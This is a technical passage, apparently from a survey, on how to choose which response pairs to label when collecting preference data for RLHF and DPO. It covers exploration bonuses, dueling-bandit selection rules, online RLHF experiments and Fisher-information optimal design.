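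Suppose annotators have compared responses A and B many times, and the model has learned that A should be three times as probable as B. Nobody has seen response C. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between A and B, so it is the same whether the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.72, 0.24 and 0.04 or 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. If the reference model mostly writes A and B, the bonus favors the second set, and the model starts to produce C. If C then loses its comparisons, the DPO loss lowers its probability again, and if C wins, the model has found a better answer.

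This strategy is called optimism in the face of uncertainty, because it treats an untested option as good until there is evidence against it. It doesn't need an ensemble, since the DPO loss already penalizes changes that contradict existing labels. But the bonus applies whether C is promising or gibberish, so its strength matters.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues derived nearly the same term from a reward-model objective that includes a bonus for predicting that some response is much better than the reference model's. Their method, SELM, starts from an existing dataset with two responses per prompt. The current model writes a third, a small ranking model orders all three, and the best and worst become the training pair. The newly trained model becomes the reference model for the next round. In their tests, a very small $\alpha$ made SELM behave like ordinary DPO, and a large one made it less effective.

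Both methods improved on the same procedure without the bonus, but not by much. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that measures win rate against a fixed opponent and adjusts for response length, the results were:

| Method and starting model | Before training | Three rounds without bonus | Three rounds with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELM, Zephyr-7B | 8.0% | 22.2% | 24.3% |
| SELM, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 33.2% | 34.7% |
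| XPO, Llama-3-8B | 9.1% | 27.3% | 29.4% |

Most of the gain came from repeated rounds of DPO, and the bonus added about two points or less. Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can change the win rate by 3 to 4 points. They also evaluated a model from an earlier project, trained without a bonus on the best and worst of eight samples. It scored higher than XPO on AlpacaEval 2 (31.7 percent) but lower on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark (23.1 against 27.2). XPO generated a quarter as many responses, so its advantage may lie more in saving computation than in producing a better final model.

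DEPO, the 2026 method of Zhang, Tang and colleagues, adds an explicit estimate of uncertainty:

$$b(x,y,y') = \gamma \sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1} \psi}.$$

This is the formula from the Bayesian linear head, applied to the difference $\psi$ between two responses' representations. $V$ summarizes the past comparisons, as $H$ did for the linear head, and $\gamma$ is a scaling factor. In the theoretical version of DEPO, the bonus is the average of $\sigma(\text{implicit margin} + b)$ over responses the model generates, which rewards it for generating responses when it is uncertain how they compare with others.

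After three rounds on a Llama-3-8B model, DEPO reached 41.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 38.2 for XPO and 36.1 for DPO, with reported uncertainties below 0.7 points. DEPO also collected more varied comparisons, scoring 0.81 out of 1 on a measure of how evenly the differences between responses spread across the representation, compared with 0.73 for DPO. In a separate test on programming problems, where the program that passed more test cases won the comparison, the model trained with DEPO solved 18.8 percent of medium-difficulty problems, compared with 14.5 percent for the model trained with DPO.

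It is less clear that the uncertainty estimate caused these gains. Averaging over the model's own responses would require new samples at every update, so the practical version uses responses already collected. For each of these responses, $b$ is a constant inside the logistic function, which is steepest at 0 and flattens on either side. At the start of training, when the implicit reward is 0, a larger $b$ therefore weakens the bonus's effect on that response, although in theory it should increase exploration there.

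### What to compare a new response with

A new response is informative only if it is compared with a suitable one. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, argue that earlier methods with exploration bonuses often choose the wrong response for comparison. In VPO, a related method, the bonus favors responses whose reward is uncertain relative to a fixed baseline, but both responses in each comparison come from the current model. Suppose the baseline is a good response and the model has tried only two poor ones. Both stay uncertain relative to the baseline, so the model keeps producing them and comparing them with each other, and the labels never show that the baseline is better. Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16 percent, this continues for a number of rounds that grows exponentially as $\beta$ shrinks.

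Drawing the second response from the reference model, as XPO does, avoids this problem but fails when the reference model is poor. Suppose the reference model nearly always gives a response with a true reward of 0, while the current model has found two responses with true rewards of 10 and 8. Each beats the reference response more than 99.9 percent of the time, so the labels barely help to tell which of the two is better. If the two were compared directly, the better one would win 88 percent of the time, so a few labels would probably be enough to identify it.

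Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current model with one from the previous round's model, and measuring the bonus against that previous model. The comparison model then improves along with the current one, and the labels reduce uncertainty about the reward differences that matter for the next improvement. Over $T$ rounds, the total shortfall from the best achievable model grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, which is close to $\sqrt{T}$ for small $\beta$. It grows only polynomially with the range of rewards, whereas the guarantee for XPO grows exponentially, a dependence that Xie and colleagues had considered intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model.

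The proof covers a single prompt with a finite list of responses, and the paper reports no experiments. The bound also grows at least as fast as the square of the number of possible responses, which is extremely large for text. SELM as implemented updates its reference model every round, so the example with a fixed, poor reference model doesn't directly apply to it. The poor results of mixed pairs in the test by Zhang, Tang and colleagues do fit the argument, since half of those responses came from a reference model that never improved.

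### Sampling that corrects for the logistic curve

PILAF changes how the model samples its responses. Feng and colleagues start from a mismatch in preference training, which corrects errors in the predicted probability of winning even though the final model's quality depends on errors in the margin. If the model estimates a margin of 0 when the true margin is 2, it predicts a probability of 50 percent instead of 88 percent, which is a large error. If it estimates a margin of 4 when the true margin is 6, it predicts 98.2 percent instead of 99.8 percent, and training barely corrects the mistake.

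The theoretical version of the method compensates by generating more pairs with large implicit margins. It uses two altered versions of the current model:

$$\pi^{+} \propto \pi_\theta \left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \pi^{-} \propto \pi_\theta \left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{-\beta}.$$

One version of the model goes further in the direction training has already moved it, and a second goes part of the way back toward the reference model. At least half the time, the system draws one response from each. Otherwise it draws two ordinary samples. For a given prompt, this mixture multiplies the frequency of a pair with implicit margin $\Delta$ by an amount proportional to $2 + e^{\Delta} + e^{-\Delta}$, which equals 1 divided by the slope of the logistic function at $\Delta$. Pairs with an implicit margin of 2 become 2.4 times as common, relative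 to pairs with a margin of 0, as they are under ordinary sampling. The extra pairs cancel the flattening of the logistic curve, so each training step points approximately toward higher true reward, after the penalty for leaving the reference model. The approximation is good only while the implicit margins are close to the true ones.

Feng and colleagues report that a simplified version of PILAF, tested on Llama-3.1-8B, reduced annotation and computing by more than 40 percent when they collected new comparisons after each pass through the training data. A reward model both labeled the comparisons and scored the results, so the experiments don't show how much human annotation the method would save.

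PILAF favors larger margins, but this need not lead to the predictable comparisons that Li and Yan warn about. $\beta$ is usually small, so $\pi^{+}$ and $\pi^{-}$ both stay close to the current model, whereas a fixed reference model can fall far behind it.

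## Rules for picking two responses to compare

A prompt with 16 candidate responses gives 120 possible pairs, and one with 100 candidates gives 4,950, but the annotator usually judges only one pair per prompt. Most of the rules for choosing that pair come from research on repeated decisions under uncertainty, which predates large language models.

### The dueling bandit

In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler has several slot machines with unknown average payouts and a limited number of plays. Playing the machine that has paid best so far is safe, but another might pay more, and the gambler can find out only by using plays on it. In a dueling bandit, the gambler plays two machines at once and learns only which did better. In a contextual dueling bandit, the best machine also depends on information that the gambler sees before each play.

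Collecting preference data fits this description. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) treats the prompt as the context, the responses as the actions and the annotator as a "preference oracle" that decides each duel. The gambler plays the same slot machines repeatedly, but the responses to a new prompt have usually never been compared before. A label therefore helps with later prompts only if the reward model can generalize from it.

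*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) traces dueling bandits to work by Yue and colleagues in 2012. Dudík and colleagues added context to the problem in 2015, and in 2021 Saha proposed an algorithm with near-optimal regret for a fixed number of options. Regret is the total amount by which the chosen options fall short of the best one. Regret matters when poor options do harm during the experiment, as when a search engine tests two rankings on its visitors. A paid annotator loses nothing by reading a poor response, so the developer cares mainly about the final model. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, restrict their experiments to this setting and leave aside live applications that ask users to compare two responses, where regret would matter again.

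### Four rules on one example

Suppose a language model has written four responses to a prompt and an ensemble of reward models has scored them. The bounds in this table are one standard deviation above and below the mean. The last column is calculated by assuming the four rewards are independent and normally distributed.

| Response | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound | Probability of being the best |
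|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 75% |
| B | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1% |
| C | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 2.2 | 20% |
| D | −0.5 | 1.5 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 4% |

The model's quality estimates for A and B have little uncertainty. C could be better than both or much worse. D is probably poor, but the estimate of how poor is very uncertain.

**Boltzmann sampling** needs only a point estimate, meaning a single predicted reward for each response. It draws two different responses at random, and the probability of drawing response $i$ first is

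$$q_i = \frac{\exp(r_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/\tau)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the draw favors high rewards. At a temperature of 1, A has a 49 percent chance of coming first, B 29 percent, C 18 percent and D 4 percent. At 0.1, the pair is A and B about 99 percent of the time. At very high temperatures the rule turns into random selection.

Comparing A and B is a poor use of a label. The model already scores A about 0.5 higher than B, so A should win about 62 percent of the time, and one more result will hardly change that estimate. The result also won't show whether C is better than either. Boltzmann sampling can't account for how little this label would add because it doesn't use the standard deviations.

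**Infomax** picks the pair whose outcome the ensemble is least sure about. In the version that Dwaracherla and colleagues tested, the rule selects the pair for which the heads' predicted probabilities have the highest variance. Melikidze and colleagues instead use the bounds. Writing $\overline r$ and $\underline r$ for the upper and lower bound on a reward, they select the pair that maximizes

$$\sigma\big(\overline r_j - \underline r_k\big) - \sigma\big(\underline r_j - \overline r_k\big),$$

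the difference between the highest and lowest plausible probability that $j$ beats $k$. For C and D, the probability could be anywhere from 23 to 98.5 percent, a range of 75 points. That is the widest of the six pairs, followed by B and C at 55 points, and the variance version also chooses C and D.

Although D is the least certain response, A and D have a range of only 30 points because A would win most of the time even if D were much better than its average score.

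**Double Thompson sampling** builds on Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933. Ordinary Thompson sampling draws a reward function at random from those that are still plausible and picks the option with the highest reward under that function. With an ensemble, this means choosing a head at random and taking its highest-scoring response. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) extended the method to duels. In the version for language models, the system draws two heads and compares the highest-scoring response from each. If both heads give the same response, the system redraws the second head until it gets a different one, and after a fixed number of failures it picks the second response at random.

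A response's chance of coming first is therefore its probability of being the best. In the example, the rule selects A and C about 78 percent of the time, A and D 16 percent, A and B 3 percent, and C and D 2 percent. It still selects D sometimes because D could be the best.

**MaxMinLCB** gets a similar result without drawing anything at random. Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause, in *Bandits with Preference Feedback*, a 2024 paper, treat the choice as a game in which one player moves first and the other replies. The rule uses the lower bound on the probability of winning, $\sigma(\underline r_j - \overline r_k)$:

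1. For each response, find the opponent against which this lower bound is smallest.
2. Take the response for which that smallest value is highest.
3. Compare it with the opponent found in step 1.

A's lower bound is 55 percent against B, 40 percent against C and 69 percent against D, so its minimum is 40 percent, against C. The minimum is 31 percent for B, 8 percent for C and 1 percent for D. The rule picks A because it has the highest minimum, and compares it with C. According to *Bandits with Preference Feedback*, the choice has to balance exploration and exploitation both within each pair and from round to round. In this pair, A is the strong option and C is the uncertain one. As labels reduce the uncertainty about C, another response may replace it as A's opponent.

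Some systems combine these rules. Singhal and colleagues follow SEA, the system from *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, in choosing one response by Thompson sampling and pairing it with the candidate on which the ensemble disagrees most. Before choosing the opponent, they discard candidates for which the heads, on average, predict a near tie. In the example, Thompson sampling would usually pick A, and this filter would remove B. The algorithm measures disagreement by the variance of the predicted margin, which makes D the opponent. If it used the variance of the predicted probability, as infomax does, the opponent would be C.

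### Learning every reward or finding the best response

Infomax is suited to learning the rewards of all the responses, while double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB focus on finding the best one. In the example, the main uncertainty about which response is best is whether C is better than A, which has a probability of 21 percent. If the annotator compares them directly, the probability rises to 43 percent when C wins and falls to 10 percent when A wins. If the annotator compares C with D, as infomax proposes, the probability changes to 26 or 7 percent, depending on which wins. This comparison gives more information about D, but D is unlikely to be the best response.

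How much this matters depends on what the reward model is for. If a system keeps only the highest-scoring of many responses, it doesn't matter whether the model scores D at −0.5 or −2, as long as D stays below A. If the reward model is used for reinforcement learning, low scores matter too, because training uses them to make poor responses less likely. A label on D might also teach the reward model about a flaw that appears in otherwise good responses to other prompts.

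The two aims overlap, since a system that knows every reward also knows which response is best. Melikidze and colleagues note that infomax has a bound on the number of labels needed to identify the best response, while double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB have regret guarantees. Neither kind of guarantee ensures that the collected pairs will be good training data for DPO. Melikidze and colleagues found that these bandit rules can do worse than random selection, and proposed two alternatives, DRTS and DeltaUCB, that aim to select pairs with large differences in quality.

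### The 2024 comparison

Dwaracherla and colleagues ran an early comparison of these rules on a language model. The models are now old, but the experiment is still the main evidence for preferring double Thompson sampling to infomax. For each prompt from a public Anthropic dataset, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, and the rule under test picked two. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on Anthropic's human comparisons simulated the annotator. It judged the pairs in batches of 32, and after each batch the system updated its own reward model on the most recent 3,200 comparisons.

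The researchers never updated the language model. They measured progress with best-of-N sampling. Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts, the learned reward model picked the one it scored highest for each prompt, and the simulated annotator compared that response with an ordinary Gemini Nano response. The baseline, passive exploration, trained the reward model on two ordinary samples per prompt.

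Double Thompson sampling had the highest win rates, averaged over five random seeds. With about a tenth as many labels, it matched the level that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Boltzmann sampling was the best rule that used only a point estimate. It worked best at low temperatures, where it mostly compares the two responses with the highest predicted rewards. It still fell well short of double Thompson sampling, which suggests that the uncertainty estimates mattered as well as the focus on good responses.

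The researchers suggest that infomax fell behind because it kept collecting information that didn't help to find better responses. That explanation fits the worked example, but the evaluation also favored double Thompson sampling, because best-of-100 depends almost entirely on whether the reward model ranks the top responses correctly. A test of the whole ranking might have shown a smaller gap between the two methods.

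One of their examples shows how a point estimate can go wrong and stay wrong. For one test prompt, the simulated annotator preferred one response 57.5 percent of the time. After 40,000 labels, the reward model trained with double Thompson sampling favored that response, while the one trained with Boltzmann sampling favored the other. Both models had been wrong at some point, but the ensemble's interval had always included the correct preference, so the preference remained uncertain under double Thompson sampling. A single prompt can't show how often this happens, and favoring the wrong response is a small error when the preference is only 57.5 percent.

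### Selection combined with online training

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2026) reports a much larger experiment. This time the language model, a version of Gemma with 9 billion parameters, learned along with the reward model. The researchers took about 200,000 training prompts from an internal collection covering writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects, and gathered one comparison per prompt. They simulated the annotator with another reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, which made each choice at random according to its Bradley-Terry probability.

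They compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Who writes the responses | When the models learn | Pair for the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The initial model | After all labels are in | Two samples |
| Periodic RLHF | The latest retrained model | From scratch after every 25,600 labels | Two samples |
| Online RLHF | The current model | After every 64 labels | Two of 16 samples, at random |
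| Information-directed exploration | The current model | After every 64 labels | The two of 16 with the highest variance |

Information-directed exploration uses the variance version of infomax. Its reward model has a main head and an ensemble of 100 pairs of small networks. In each pair, one network keeps its random initial weights and the other learns from the labels. The ensemble increases the number of parameters by well under 5 percent. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the complete system matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000.

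### What online training contributes

That tenfold figure compares the last algorithm in the table with the first, so it combines the effects of online training and active selection. Among other changes, moving from offline to online RLHF keeps the responses on-policy as the model improves. Periodic RLHF shares some of this advantage, but it retrains from scratch each time, so very frequent updates take a lot of compute.

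Online and offline RLHF also train the language model on different pairs. Offline RLHF uses two random samples per prompt for this step. Online RLHF adds the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 samples, then trains on another batch of prompts using the reward model's scores instead of requesting labels. Some of online RLHF's advantage may come from this extra training signal rather than from more frequent updates.

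Another change is what the researchers call an affirmative nudge. For two responses $y$ and $y'$, the main part of the update to the language model is

$$\Big(p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\Big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Here $p$ is the reward model's predicted probability that $y$ wins, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to change the weights to make $y$ more probable. The nudge $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Suppose $p = 0.6$. Without a nudge, training raises the probability of $y$ and lowers that of $y'$, each with a strength of 0.10. With a nudge of 0.02, the strengths are 0.12 for $y$ and 0.08 for $y'$. A separate term keeps the model close to a running average of its recent weights.

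Without the nudge, online training improved for a while and then collapsed. The researchers also tried stopping at an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, but neither worked as well. They present the nudge as a practical remedy and don't prove why it works. It may work because lowering the probability of a response moves that probability to other text, which may be worse, while the nudge makes the responses the model writes slightly more likely on balance.

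Having a separate reward model also mattered. Asghari and colleagues tried updating the language model directly from the labels, as online versions of DPO do. They report that their best result was somewhat better than offline RLHF but not competitive with online RLHF. This result covers only the variants they tried, with settings they chose.

### What selection adds

Comparing online RLHF with information-directed exploration isolates the effect of selection much better. Both algorithms generate 16 responses from the current model, update after every 64 labels and use the nudge. Their reward models differ slightly: the main head is a small network in one and a single linear layer in the other. But the researchers found that the small network didn't help the other algorithms. The remaining difference is how each algorithm chooses the pair for the annotator.

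Selection improved the win rate further. A reviewer of the paper in The Weekly Salt newsletter's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* notes that periodic and plain online RLHF both help but fall short of the full system. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration each bring very large gains. However, they report the tenfold reduction in labels only for the two combined, so it can't be attributed to choosing better pairs alone.

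Their examples suggest that some of the improvement comes from avoiding pairs of responses that mean the same thing. Random selection from one model's samples will sometimes pick such a pair, which wastes the label. In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. Among 16 responses, the pair with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the highest is "positive" and "Neutral."

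These examples come from the initial reward model, before it was trained on any labels. The heads' disagreement then reflects only their random starting weights, so it is greatest for responses with very different representations. Early on, infomax therefore works much like a rule that picks two dissimilar responses. Comparing it with such a rule would show how much the learned uncertainty adds, but none of the four algorithms is a rule of this kind.

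The choice of infomax is surprising because several of the same researchers found double Thompson sampling much better in 2024. The new experiment doesn't include double Thompson sampling. Infomax's weakness may matter less here because the candidates come from the current model, which produces fewer poor responses as it improves. Training also uses the lowest-scoring response for each prompt as an example to avoid, so the reward model needs to be accurate at the bottom of the ranking as well as the top. In the 2024 experiment, the candidates came from a fixed model and only the highest-scoring response counted.

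### The thousandfold projection

The paper's best-known number is a 1,000-fold gain at a million labels, which would mean that information-directed exploration with a million labels matches offline RLHF with a billion. This is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted a curve to the win rates of each algorithm,

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are constants that differ between the algorithms. A larger $b$ means that the win rate approaches 100 percent faster. They then extended both curves and calculated how many labels offline RLHF would need to catch up.

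With curves of this form, the projected gain is proportional to $n$ raised to the power $b_1/b_0 - 1$, where $b_1$ is the parameter for information-directed exploration and $b_0$ is the parameter for offline RLHF. A gain that grows from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million implies that $b_1$ is about 2.2 times $b_0$. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The projection also assumes that the offline curve keeps its shape up to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as the experiment used.

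The same simulator supplied the training labels and calculated the final win rates, so a model that learned to exploit the simulator's errors would also score well. Asghari and colleagues chose a simulator much larger than Gemma so that its choices would be too complex for the trained model to represent easily, as human choices may be. No people labeled new comparisons or judged the results. The newsletter's reviewer considers the saving within the simulator well supported, but is less confident that the same curve would hold with real annotators or stronger models.

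Other groups can't easily check the result, because the prompts are internal and the researchers say they don't intend to give enough detail to reproduce it. They also developed all four algorithms by trial and error, so the size of the gap depends partly on how well they tuned each one.

### Results with DPO

Singhal and colleagues tested a similar combination of selection and frequent updates with open models and online DPO. Their passive baseline drew two responses from the current model for each prompt. SEA drew 20, chose a pair with the mixed rule, and updated the language model and the ensemble as labels arrived. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, and a fixed reward model supplied the preference labels.

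After training, the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Starting model | Before training | Passive online DPO | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 8.1% | 8.8% with 64,000 labels | 11.5% with 45,300 labels |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 10.1% | 12.9% with 64,000 labels | 14.2% with 45,300 labels |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 29.7% | 40.5% with 38,400 labels | 44.4% with 27,300 labels |

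SEA did better with about 30 percent fewer labels, and AlpacaEval's judge was independent of the reward model that supplied the labels. The improvement may not be due to pair selection alone, because SEA also trains the language model on comparisons that its own ensemble labels. The largest model's results come from a single run of each method, and the passive results for the smaller models also come from single runs.

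## How much one comparison teaches a reward model

An ensemble of reward models estimates the value of a label from how much the models disagree. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, a single model is enough, because Fisher information gives the value of a label directly. Statisticians have long used Fisher information to plan experiments, such as tests of different drug doses, and several research groups now apply it to preference data.

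### The information in a single comparison

Suppose a list of numbers, $\phi(x,y)$, describes each response. One number might measure accuracy and another friendliness. The reward is $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\theta$ now stands for the feature weights that training has to estimate. Only the difference between the two responses' features, $z = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$, affects a comparison, and under the Bradley-Terry model $y_1$ wins with probability $p = \sigma(\theta^\top z)$.

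Let $c$ be 1 if the annotator picks $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the label is $c\log p + (1-c)\log(1-p)$, and its gradient with respect to the weights is $(c-p)\,z$. Each label therefore moves the estimated weights along $z$. If $p$ is 0.9, the gradient is $0.1z$ for the expected choice and $-0.9z$ for the unexpected one.

Fisher information is the average of this gradient multiplied by its own transpose. The term $(c-p)^2$ equals $(1-p)^2$ with probability $p$ and $p^2$ with probability $1-p$, which averages to $p(1-p)$. The information in one comparison is therefore

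$$I(z) = p(1-p)\, z z^\top.$$

The number $p(1-p)$ measures how unpredictable the answer is. It is 0.25 when the two responses are equally likely to win, 0.09 when one has a 90 percent chance of winning, and about 0.01 when one has a 99 percent chance. The matrix $zz^\top$, the outer product of $z$ with itself, represents how far apart the two responses are in feature space and in which direction. If they differ only in friendliness, their labels provide no information about the weight of accuracy, however many annotators compare them.

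Liu and colleagues conclude from the formula that an informative comparison has a large feature difference and an outcome that isn't nearly certain. These requirements often conflict, since a large difference tends to make the winner obvious.

### The best comparison with one feature

With a single feature, the conflict has an exact solution. If the true weight is 1 and the responses differ by $a$, the true margin is also $a$ and the information is $a^2 p(1-p)$:

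| Feature difference $a$ | Chance that the better response wins | $p(1-p)$ | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.28 |

The most informative comparison is one where the model predicts the annotator's choice with about 92 percent probability. An exact tie provides no information here because the responses are identical in the only feature that matters. At a difference of 4, the annotator would nearly always pick the same response even if the weight were somewhat higher or lower.

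Information from separate labels adds up, and the standard error of the estimated weight is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With 100 labels, the standard error is about 0.15 if every comparison has a difference of 2.4 and 0.23 if every comparison has a difference of 1. It would take about 220 labels to reach 0.15 with comparisons that have a difference of 1.

The best feature difference is 2.4 divided by the true weight, because the optimum is at a true margin of 2.4. Choosing it therefore requires knowing the weight that the labels are used to estimate. *Predictive case control designs for modification learning* (2020) describes the same difficulty for logistic regression with one parameter, where the best design uses two symmetric points whose position depends on the parameter's true value. In preference data, those two points are the same comparison with the responses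 swapped.

If the true weight is 1 but the current estimate is 0.5, the formula recommends a difference of 4.8, which yields only 0.19 units of information. With an estimate of 2, it recommends a difference of 1.2, which yields 0.26. *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* therefore calls for good initial estimates. Comparing responses at a variety of differences also protects against a poor estimate. According to *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015), a design that works for many possible weights usually needs more distinct points than one made for a single value.

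The 92 percent figure doesn't apply to comparisons that differ in several features. Suppose accuracy and friendliness each have a weight of 1, and one response is 3 points more accurate but 3 points less friendly. The predicted margin is 0, but the responses differ greatly in both features, and the label helps show which quality the annotator values more. The information about the difference between the two weights is $3^2 \times 0.25 = 2.25$. The same label gives no information about the sum of the weights. To estimate the sum, the developer needs a comparison where one response is better overall.

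### Adding up the information

To decide what to ask next, one has to know what earlier labels have already covered. The accumulated information matrix adds up their contributions:

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i z_i^\top.$$

$I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant that makes $H$ invertible before there are enough labels. The uncertainty norm of a new comparison is

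$$\|z\|_{H^{-1}} = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z},$$

which is approximately the standard error of its predicted margin. The Bayesian linear head uses the same expression for the uncertainty of a single response.

Suppose past labels provided 100 units of information about accuracy and 4 about friendliness, with no overlap. A new comparison whose responses differ by 1 in accuracy has an uncertainty norm of 0.1, while one whose responses differ by 1 in friendliness has a norm of 0.5, so the second is probably the better one to label next.

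D-optimal design turns this into a rule by choosing the comparisons that make the determinant of $H$ as large as possible. The plausible values of the weights form an ellipsoid, and its volume shrinks in proportion to 1 divided by the square root of the determinant. Finding the best set of 500 comparisons among 20,000 would mean checking an impossible number of combinations, so the greedy version adds one at a time. Adding a comparison changes the determinant to

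$$\det(H)\,\big(1 + p(1-p)\,\|z\|^2_{H^{-1}}\big),$$

so the greedy rule picks the comparison with the highest $p(1-p)\,\|z\|^2_{H^{-1}}$. In the example, the determinant is 400. If both new comparisons are close calls, the one about accuracy raises it to 401 and the one about friendliness to 425. Afterwards the information about friendliness is 4.25, so a second comparison of the same kind is worth slightly less. This update doesn't depend on which response wins, which means that the rule can fill a whole batch before any labels arrive.

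BALD, the mutual-information score, has the same aim. *Active Reward Modeling* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) points out that if the uncertainty about the weights follows a normal distribution, minimizing its entropy is the same as maximizing the determinant of the matrix. An ensemble uses samples to estimate the uncertainty that the matrix gives by formula.

The formula assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct, that all annotators share one set of weights, and that their errors are independent. It also assumes that the features are fixed and include everything that affects the choice, and that there are enough labels for the estimate to be close to the truth.

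Differences in annotator reliability are the easiest to add. If a known factor $b$ multiplies the true margin for an annotator, the information becomes $b^2 p(1-p)\,zz^\top$. At a true margin of 2, an annotator with a factor of one half provides less than half as much information as one with a factor of 1. At a true margin of 6, the less reliable annotator provides over four times as much, because the more reliable one almost never picks the weaker response.

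### Applying the formula to a neural reward model

Real responses don't come with features such as accuracy already measured. Shen and colleagues, whose paper was first a preprint titled *Reviving The Classics*, take their features from the reward model itself. This is a small network with three hidden layers of 64 units, and its input is a language model's representation of the prompt and response. The last layer computes a weighted sum of 64 numbers, and they use those numbers as $\phi$.

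They benchmarked eight selection rules, including these:

| Rule | What it favors |
|---|---|
| D-optimal | A large determinant for the new batch alone |
| Past-aware D-optimal | A large determinant for the new batch plus all earlier comparisons |
| Entropy | Predictions closest to 50 percent |
| Maximum difference | The largest predicted margins |
| Design matrix | Varied feature differences, ignoring $p(1-p)$ |
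| Coreset | A small set that gives nearly the same model as the full pool |
| BatchBALD | High mutual information between the whole batch and the model's weights |

The prompts came from Anthropic's two public datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness, with ten responses to each prompt. Three models from 2024 supplied the representations: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama-3-8B. In each round, Shen and colleagues drew 500 prompts and 20,000 possible comparisons, used a rule to select between 125 and 1,000 of those comparisons, and retrained the small network. Existing reward models simulated the annotator. The tests measured how well the trained network ranked 500 responses to each new prompt and how highly the simulated annotator scored its top-ranked response.

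Both D-optimal rules did better than the other rules on both datasets, and their results varied less over five random seeds. In a smaller test with two-dimensional data, entropy kept selecting points with similar rewards, while maximum difference compared a few extreme points with many others. The D-optimal rule spread its comparisons out and often compared several points with the same one, which makes those points' rewards easier to relate.

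Smaller batches also helped the D-optimal rules. More frequent retraining keeps the estimates of $p$ up to date, but the way Shen and colleagues fill a batch may also contribute. They score every candidate once, by how strongly the determinant for the whole pool depends on it, instead of adding comparisons one by one. A candidate's score stays the same after a near-copy has entered the batch, so large batches can contain redundant comparisons.

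Another of their results may depend on the simulated annotator. With every selection rule, the reward model learned faster when responses to different prompts could also be compared, and the entropy rule improved the most. A reward model used as the annotator scores every response on one scale, so it can easily compare a good poem with a mediocre answer about taxes. People may have no consistent opinion on that. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons make sense only if a single reward scale exists across prompts.

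### A test with biased judges

A September 2026 test by another group gives the D-optimal rules qualified support. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. Selection rules chose 256 to 1,024 comparisons for an AI judge to label, and the reward model trained on those labels together with 32 to 512 human labels. The results are averages over 17 judges and 15 random splits of the data.

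| Rule | Regret, in thousandths | Agreement with held-out human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model, no new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Random selection | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Entropy | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Past-aware D-optimal | 2.46 | 58.19% |
| Adjusted for judge bias | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Regret here measures how far the behavior implied by the learned reward is from that implied by a reference reward fitted to separate human labels. Selecting comparisons with the D-optimal rules halved regret compared with random selection but didn't improve predictions of human choices. All the reward models used only two features, which may have left little room to improve accuracy. Selecting by entropy did worse than adding no labels.

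The last row is Du and colleagues' own method. Fisher information measures what a label reveals about whatever produced it, and an AI judge's choices reflect its biases as well as the qualities that people value. If longer responses are usually also more accurate, a judge's preference for them could come from either. Du and colleagues estimate the judge's bias along with the reward and subtract the information that the two share:

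$$I_{\text{eff}} = A - C D^{-1} C^\top.$$

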